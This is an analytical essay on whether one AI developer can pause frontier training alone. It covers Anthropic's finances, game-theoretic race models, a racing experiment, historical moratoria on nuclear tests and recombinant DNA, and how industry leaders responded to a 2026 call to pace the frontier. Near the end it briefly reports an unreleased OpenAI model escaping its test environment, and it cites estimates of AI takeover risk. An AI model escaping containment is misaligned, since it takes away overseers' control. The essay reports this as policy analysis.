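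Control is concentrated at other developers too. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. The leaders of these companies can't easily blame ordinary shareholders for the decision not to pause.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status lets the directors give up profit for safety, but it doesn't require them to pause, however great the danger. A board that believed humanity was better off with Anthropic in front could cite the same purpose as a reason to race. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the duty might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. If any did, they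 had little effect, since the shares sold at $83, above the company's first proposed range of $70 to $78.

### Options between racing and stopping

The losses a developer risks depend on what it chooses to suspend. If it halts large training runs and keeps selling its current models, it protects its revenue for some months and can use its chips for other work, but it falls behind in developing the next model. If it instead delays the release of a finished model, it loses sales immediately but may not fall behind technically, because its researchers still have the model. The lost sales may be large, since Anthropic attributed its growth in 2026 mainly to new models and products.

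Claude Mythos Preview shows that limiting a release need not alarm investors. Anthropic offered the model only to about two hundred vetted organisations. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, and it announced the restricted release between those dates. Many other things were going well for Anthropic, so the restriction may still have cost it sales.

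Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a third option in June, which Willison reproduced. The developer with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard thought that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing and that no company could get far ahead of the others. He doesn't want AI to slow down, but he argued that companies that do should start by slowing themselves.

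Under the proposal, a developer would avoid most commercial losses. It could sell its best model to everyone, including rivals, and keep training new ones with the help of older tools. Its researchers would lose some of the speed they gain from the best model, but they could still use the next-best one. The greater loss would be to the developer's lead, because competitors could use its best model to overtake it. Rivals would therefore keep advancing the frontier, and the former leader could then go back to using its own best model.

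Anthropic had just done the reverse. It used its best models for its own research, and when it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it included a hidden safeguard that made the model less useful to people developing rival systems. After an outcry, it made the safeguard visible but kept the restriction. Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of the model's traffic, so lifting it would bring in little extra revenue and mainly help competitors.

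### What Anthropic says it has given up

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The evidence that it gave up revenue is fairly good. In February the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The contract was worth about 1% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter, but the company told a court that the dispute put billions in revenue at risk. The dispute was still going on in October, when Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

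However, this refusal concerned how customers use the models and did not slow the models' development. Anthropic may also have recovered what the refusal cost it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the fight strengthened the company's reputation with businesses that want AI they can trust, and that markets reward visible restraint, such as a public refusal, but not restraint inside a training programme. If so, a developer that paused would do better to announce the pause and let outsiders confirm it.

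There is less evidence that Anthropic has given up parts of its lead. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave rivals some time to catch up commercially, and in November the company delayed a training run and introduced its 14-day waiting period. These are real sacrifices, though small so far. But in February it dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The evidence therefore supports Amodei's statement well on revenue, but Anthropic has yet to give up much speed.

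### Ruin or rank

Critics say a company this valuable is pursuing gain rather than avoiding ruin. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to commercial ambition, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public." The figures mostly support this view. If a pause halved Anthropic's value, the company would still be worth about $750 billion, roughly twice its value in February. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the listing price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them.

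The critics' argument is weaker when it comes to the contracts, because Anthropic can't pay its bills with a high valuation. If a year's pause ended its growth for good, the payments due from late 2027 could bankrupt it, or at least force it to renegotiate on poor terms. But this danger is recent, and the company largely created it. Its purchase commitments, which make up about a third of the total, rose almost sixfold in the first nine months of 2026, from $55 billion to about $314 billion, according to Deutscher. A developer that wanted to be able to pause could sign shorter contracts, or pay more for the right to cancel them.

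A three-month pause would threaten Anthropic's growth, share price and rank, but almost certainly not its survival. A year's pause would threaten its survival only if customers failed to return once training resumed and investors refused to cover the shortfall. OpenAI could be more vulnerable because it has not yet raised money from a listing, but this is hard to judge without its accounts. Google and Meta make most of their money from other businesses, and SpaceX also has its rockets, so all three could stop training frontier models for a year and remain very large companies.

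## Is racing the only rational choice?

A developer that would survive a pause might still earn more by racing, and many people mean this when they say that no company can stop alone. They usually base the argument on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Axios, for example, described AI developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. But the developers' situation could match several other games instead, and in some of them pausing is the rational choice.

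### Four games from one table

Suppose Alder has one rival, Rowan. Each company must decide once whether to pause training or race, without knowing what the other will do. If no disaster happens, they receive the payoffs below. The numbers are illustrative and could stand for profit or anything else the companies want.

| | Rowan pauses | Rowan races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3 each | Alder 1, Rowan 4 |
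| **Alder races** | Alder 4, Rowan 1 | 2 each |

Racing can also cause a disaster that wipes out both companies, leaving each with a payoff of 0. The chance of this is q if only one company races, p if both race, and zero if both pause. A choice's average payoff is its payoff without a disaster multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens.

If Rowan pauses, Alder gets 3 by pausing too and 4(1 − q) by racing. Pausing is better if q is above 25%, because 4(1 − q) is then less than 3.

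If Rowan races, Alder gets 1 − q by pausing and 2(1 − p) by racing. Pausing is better if 1 − q > 2(1 − p), or p > (1 + q)/2. This condition is hard to meet, since p has to be above 50% even when q is almost zero. Pausing doesn't protect Alder from a disaster that Rowan causes, so it helps only if a second racer would add a lot to the danger.

Different values of p and q produce four different games. In each of them, a joint pause gives both companies 3.

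| p | q | Racing against a pauser | Racing against a racer | Pausing against a racer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 30% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Stag hunt |
| 60% | 10% | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Chicken |
| 80% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Pausing is always best |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder should race whatever Rowan does. Both companies racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither company would gain by changing its own choice alone. Each then gets 1.6 on average, about half of what it would get from a joint pause. Promising each other to pause wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

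The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Here Alder wants to do whatever Rowan does, so a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria. Neither company is tempted to cheat on a joint pause, but each fears being the only one to pause. With these numbers, Alder should pause only if it is more than about 71% sure that Rowan will.

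In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If AI development works this way, Alder wants to do the opposite of what Rowan does. If Rowan is certain to race, a second racer would make disaster so likely that Alder does better to pause and accept second place. Each company therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, so a developer's claim that it can't stop deserves some suspicion.

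If the danger is greater still, pausing is better whatever the other company does, and the two don't need an agreement.

We can't tell from public statements which of these games the real developers are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (both quoted in Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). But companies prefer a joint pause to a joint race in all four games. To tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, we would have to know whether a developer would keep to a joint pause if it could cheat and get away with it.

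### How bad a disaster would be

A payoff of 0 makes a disaster no worse for Alder than going out of business. Suppose Alder also cares about the people a disaster would kill, and so gives a disaster a payoff of −L instead of 0. Pausing is then the best reply to a pause if q is above 1/(4 + L). With L = 6 the threshold falls from 25% to 10%, and with L = 96 it falls to 1%.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. In its model, nothing changes if nobody builds it. If someone does, the builder gains W if the AI turns out safe, and everyone loses D if it doesn't. A side that builds it while the other holds back can expect to gain only if the chance that the AI turns out unsafe is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if D equals W, and 10% if D is nine times W. The essay notes that Amodei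 and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that by their own estimates they could agree not to build superintelligence.

That conclusion assumes they would consider doom much worse than winning is good. One reader replied that someone in charge of a developer might see safe superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If W is that large, holding back may not be the better choice even with a 10% risk.

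The essay also assumes that the first superintelligence settles everything, so a second racer adds no danger and p equals q. Racing is then always the best reply to racing, and the game is never chicken. This fits the view that a developer might as well continue if others will. But if two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, for example because each cuts precautions to beat the other, then p is higher than q and that view is weaker.

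Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, and that states therefore face a trust dilemma, which resembles a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

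### When companies can watch each other and respond

AI companies can watch each other for years and change course, so a model with a single decision describes the industry poorly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is all the progress it has made so far, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability.

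Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The threshold could represent the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster rate never falls, and usually rises, as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain too capable until the threshold catches up.

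Each firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The parameter α sets how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β sets how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. They also assume that firms value early profits more than late ones.

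Firms that pace develop at speed g, exactly as fast as safety improves, and run no risk. Firms that race develop at speed 1 and move further and further above the threshold. To compare the two, the economists summarise the growing danger of a race as an effective disaster rate, the constant rate that would make racing worth as much to the firms as the actual, changing rate does. Firms' choices depend on how this rate compares with two boundaries, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

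If the effective disaster rate is below 0.5, firms that start level with each other and with the safety threshold can't sustain pacing in equilibrium. When both firms race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 0.5, which adds 0.5 to the growth rate of each firm's profits. Both firms therefore expect to earn more from a joint race than from joint pacing, so they face no dilemma. The public might disagree, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses.

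When the effective disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would earn more if both paced, and each can threaten to race if the other speeds up. But if one firm is determined to race, the other does best to race as well. In the paper's example, the effective disaster rate is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

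Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The disaster rate depends on the frontier, so only the leader can lower it by slowing down.

The prisoner's dilemma disappears once firms can see each other's progress and respond to it. Whenever two firms on the safety threshold would both be better off pacing, pacing is an equilibrium. They may still race, but only because each expects the other to race.

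The pacing equilibrium has two practical drawbacks. A leader has to give up its lead by letting its rival catch up before the two can pace together. And firms that are already too far above the safety threshold will race even under the pacing strategy, because they would lose too much growth waiting for safety while their existing models remained dangerous. An agreement that would work today may therefore fail if developers try it later.

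Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep level with safety then give up less growth. If g rises from ½ to 0.9 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing also becomes less dangerous, since firms outrun safety more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this never outweighs the benefit to pacing. However, when the disaster rate rises linearly with the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progress is very fast, with g arbitrarily close to 1.

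### Hidden models and the value of information

Firms can respond to each other only if they know what their rivals are doing, but developers often use models internally before announcing them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. It then has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which its rival can never close.

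Such a lag matters only when the effective disaster rate is between the two boundaries, where firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower boundary, firms won't keep pacing anyway, and above the upper one, they can keep pacing however long the lag is. For example, with α, β and g as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.6 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead that keeps its profits about 36% higher than in a level race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from revealing their internal progress through embedded evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models.

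*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older, influential model with the opposite result. In it, teams racing to build the first powerful AI are more likely to cause a disaster when they know more about each other. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 if teams don't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

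If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, that chance rises to about 67%.

Information about rivals' capabilities does harm in Armstrong's model because it lets teams see when the race is close. A leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts its precautions almost to nothing to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also see each other's capabilities, but they see them repeatedly and can change speed in response, so one firm's restraint can encourage the other's. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they have no later chance to reward a rival for being careful.

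Even when firms can respond, faster information may do harm before it does good. *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in July, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns it has stopped only after a delay. Each firm also suspects the other may be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms trust each other very little, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if they trust each other a great deal.

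With moderate trust, the firms could either both stop at once or race to disaster. Somewhat faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm loses less by waiting and so would rather its rival stop first. If detection becomes faster still, an immediate joint stop is an equilibrium again, because each firm can stop knowing that its rival will soon notice and follow. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make a joint stop harder to reach, depending on how much the firms trust each other to begin with.

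### More racers and unequal racers

The incentive to race is usually stronger with more than two developers. In Armstrong's model with no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams would instead remove the danger, since both would then choose full safety.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) is negative for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm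 whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This resembles the argument that a lone pause achieves nothing. But in the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Experiments and past cases can help show whether real rivals would do so.

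*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three equal labs. It starts from a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the race, each lab uses half its computing power to make AI more capable. If the labs instead all used the same share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, that share would be 0.06%, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

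The gap is so large because each lab counts only part of the danger it creates, while a head start improves its own chance of winning. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much risk as the three labs would require if they decided together. The share of computing power going to capability research would be 11% with two labs and 95% with four, which is the most the model allows.

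If only one of the three labs slowed to the common level, the other two would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. Gan emphasises that this is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But a fall of 18 percentage points would be a huge benefit from one company's decision, which hardly supports the claim that a lone pause is pointless. The figures are not conclusive either way, because Gan assumed that labs would race at 50% and then chose the strength of competition to produce that result. He also assumed that each lab accounts for a third of the danger.

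A clear leader may have more reason to pause than an evenly matched competitor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to a complete stop.

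They value a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at −C. If a safe loss is worth 0 and the more capable side is very likely to win, their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if C is at least 1.6, and to a rival that races if C is at least 8.9. With twice as much uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by cutting corners.

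If one state is well ahead, the two can rationally make different choices. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the lower level of uncertainty, the leader should pause if C is above about 1.4, even if the follower races. The follower should match a pause only if C is above about 3.6. If both states put C at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader accepts this because it still has about a 62% chance of winning, without the added risk of cutting corners itself. This outcome, which the paper calls "Subversion", is a lone pause that serves the leader's interest.

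How long a leader stays ahead after stopping depends on how its rival makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a separate model of two countries to calculate that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. That follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the spread of the leader's knowledge, and it has less to learn as it closes the gap. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Frontier developers are probably closer to the second case, since several can afford very large training runs.

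### The argument that pausing is always worse

Some people think none of these calculations can justify a pause. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another essay from the LessWrong community, calls pausing "a robustly dominated strategy" no matter how dangerous superintelligence might be. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy is better whatever the other players do.

Rivals can cooperate in a repeated game because each fears retaliation later. The essay's main argument is that this deterrent could fail with AI, because the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI might gain a permanent advantage, and nobody could then retaliate. It also argues that rivals could cheat in secret, because forbidden research may look just like ordinary software development or safety work.

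Since nobody can know how likely cheating is, the author recommends choosing the option that risks the least regret. Regret is the difference between what a player gets and what the best choice would have given. A player that pauses may regret it forever if a rival wins, while one that cheats risks only punishment, which the author considers a smaller loss.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that the cheat causes a disaster. In Alder's table, if no disaster happens, pausing leaves Alder at most 1 worse off, with 3 instead of 4 or 1 instead of 2. But if Alder races while its rival pauses, and causes a disaster, it gets 0 instead of 3. Alder would therefore have less to regret by pausing. A reader similarly objected that the defector may lose too. The author conceded that the model assumes winning is worth having, and that a risk of catastrophe makes the prize "a lottery rather than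 a clear reward". With that risk included, racing dominates pausing in the table only if q is below 25% and p is below (1 + q)/2.

The argument about how the game ends is more serious, and it exposes a weakness in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In that paper's model, neither firm can ever win outright, so each can always respond to cheating. If a secret lead could become permanent before a rival noticed, the rival would respond too late. This possibility undermines cooperation that depends on retaliation, but not a joint pause in a stag hunt, where neither company wants to race while the other pauses, even if it would never be punished.

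The author also worries that a pause rewards the most reckless competitor, and this worry is harder to answer. Alder and Rowan may disagree about the danger. If Alder thinks q is 30% and Rowan thinks it is 5%, Alder would rather pause with Rowan than race alone, but Rowan would race as soon as Alder stopped. Alder can't fix this by being trustworthy if Rowan doesn't take the danger seriously. A joint pause may therefore depend on the least worried developer.

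### A better payoff is not a necessity

Even if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the rational choice whatever their rivals do, they aren't necessarily forced to race. If Rowan races, Alder expects 1.6 from racing and 0.9 from pausing, so racing is better for Alder. But we can't tell from the table whether 0.9 means bankruptcy or slightly less wealth.

Best replies don't depend on how well off the companies are. Adding 100 to every payoff in the table, including the payoff after a disaster, doesn't change either company's best replies. Racing is still the only equilibrium, but a company that pauses against a racer now expects 100.9 instead of the 101.6 it would expect from racing. So even an accurate model of payoffs alone can't show whether pausing is unacceptable in Cohen's sense.

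Even when racing is the rational choice, the loss from slowing down can be very small. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader facing a rival determined to race, slowing down until the rival catches up costs the leader only about 1.5% of its expected profits.

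## Do rivals follow when one party stops?

A lone pause achieves far more if it leads rivals to slow down too. Models of AI races rest on assumptions about how rivals would respond, so it helps to look at people, governments and companies that have had to choose whether to follow a rival that stopped.

### An experimental race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online race game. Each player acted as a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development, then saw what the other had chosen and who was ahead. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it should last nine rounds on average.

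Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe, the player earned 2 points for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. But the main reward was a prize of 100 points, worth £2, for the player who got further, and tied players split it. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

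These rules make cheating tempting even when the maximum risk is 90%. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback and could expect about 99 points.

The researchers recruited 471 people and based their main analysis on 338. They predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. Players with a maximum risk of 10% chose it somewhat more often, although the researchers added this group later. A separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices in the race.

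The rival's choice in the previous round was a better predictor. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. So players matched both restraint and recklessness to some extent. But this finding was exploratory. In the type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

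The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds. Fear of losing may explain why some players took more risks when behind, but the experiment did not measure fear.

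The game also differs from the AI industry. Players risked a few pounds, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Each race had only two players, who could see each other's choices perfectly. Even the Safe option moved a player forward at two-thirds of full speed, so choosing it meant slowing down rather than stopping. Players could not announce a stop, explain it or ask their rival to join them. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

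### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons three times, and each time it asked its rivals to do the same. It first stopped at the end of March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had been about to start, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

Meanwhile, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect all but the smaller explosions. President Eisenhower wanted a test ban and was under public pressure over radioactive fallout. He then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union also stopped. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, but Eisenhower kept to the suspension. None of the three countries tested again for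 almost three years, even though they had no treaty.

France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and by the end of the year it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest explosion ever made. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have begun preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test.

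Mikhail Gorbachev made the second attempt on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests. He extended the moratorium several times when the United States did not join. President Reagan's administration said that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, that it could not adequately verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had stopped only after a busy round of testing. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year.

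Gorbachev had more success with other Americans. In 1986 the Soviet Union let American seismologists set up instruments near its main test site, which weakened the objection that a test ban could not be verified. That summer the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, but the measure did not become law. Gorbachev halted Soviet tests again in October 1991 and called on the other nuclear powers to follow. Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

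### Biological weapons and recombinant DNA

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research. Nixon's advisers thought that the weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear arms, and that developing them could show poorer states how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

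The decision helped bring about a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty did not require routine inspections, and some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after its scientists began to defect in 1989. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union's public behaviour had suggested that it was following the American example.

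Scientists did better with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Researchers appear to have complied until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules for most of the work.

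The biologists who asked for this pause wanted to do such experiments themselves, so it delayed their own work too. It covered only some experiments, and the request included a plan for a meeting to decide what to do next. Laboratories competed for discoveries, but they depended on the same journals and often on the same public funders. A scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results.

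### Why some rivals followed

| Case | Main parties | Risk of stopping alone | Ability to check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three nuclear powers | Falling behind in weapons design | Good for large explosions | Refusal, then a joint halt |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Two superpowers | Small, given nuclear weapons | Very poor | A treaty, then secret expansion |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Two superpowers | Delays to new weapons | Fairly good | Refusal |
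| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small research community | Months of lost work | Informal, through colleagues and journals | Compliance |

Better verification does not guarantee that a rival will follow. Eisenhower eventually agreed to stop testing and Reagan refused, even though seismologists could detect tests more reliably in 1985 than in 1958. Eisenhower was looking for a way to end testing, while Reagan's administration thought that testing was worthwhile whatever the Soviet Union did. Berg's colleagues also had a reason to stop before he asked them to, since they shared many of his worries. Verification matters more for telling whether a rival has really followed, as the Soviet biological programme shows.

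Ties between the parties seem to matter more than their number. The biologists were the largest group and the only one that fully complied, because they shared funders, journals and professional standards. Frontier developers are fewer, but they compete for far more money and have no common funder that could cut them off. Outsiders can easily see model releases, but training runs are much easier to hide than nuclear explosions.

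The timing of a stop also affects how sincere it looks. The Soviet moratoriums of 1958 and 1985 both began just after a series of tests, when the Soviet Union gave up the least by stopping, and American officials pointed this out. An AI developer that paused training just after finishing its best model would invite the same suspicion.

### What AI leaders promised

Some AI leaders have expressed conditional support for a pause. Hassabis said in January that he thought he would advocate one if every competitor would join, and Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September, shortly before Amodei's first essay, that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals.

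All three statements are about joint pauses. None commits a company to stopping if a single rival does, so all three could be sincere and each company could still wait for the others. Musk's record also suggests that supporting a pause may be a poor predictor of what someone will do. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, and he launched xAI a few months later.

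### The response to Amodei's call

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) describes the next nine hours in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

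Only Altman made a specific promise. He said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In November OpenAI announced agreements for four outside organisations, including METR, to work inside the company.

Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before certain training runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. He said that pacing would mean losing some speed but that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping.

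But OpenAI had started to slow down before Amodei asked anyone to. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused", although nobody had made a formal agreement, and compared the situation to racing drivers slowing down behind a safety car. OpenAI then delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The company's caution in the autumn may therefore have had more to do with its own accidents than with Amodei's essay.

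New models kept coming after the call. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，"AI减速"又成空话* (2026), a Chinese article published a week later, concluded that the slowdown had not happened, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all seemed to be testing their next models. In late September the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) listed five new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most were cheaper or mid-range models, and the companies had probably begun work on them before the essay, so the releases are weak evidence of whether training slowed afterwards.

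Anthropic did not stop anything in September, so its rivals cannot fairly be said to have refused to follow it. It committed only to outside evaluators, and OpenAI copied that commitment, but slowing down together proved harder. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree.

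On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a step that rivals would lose more by copying. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would do the same.

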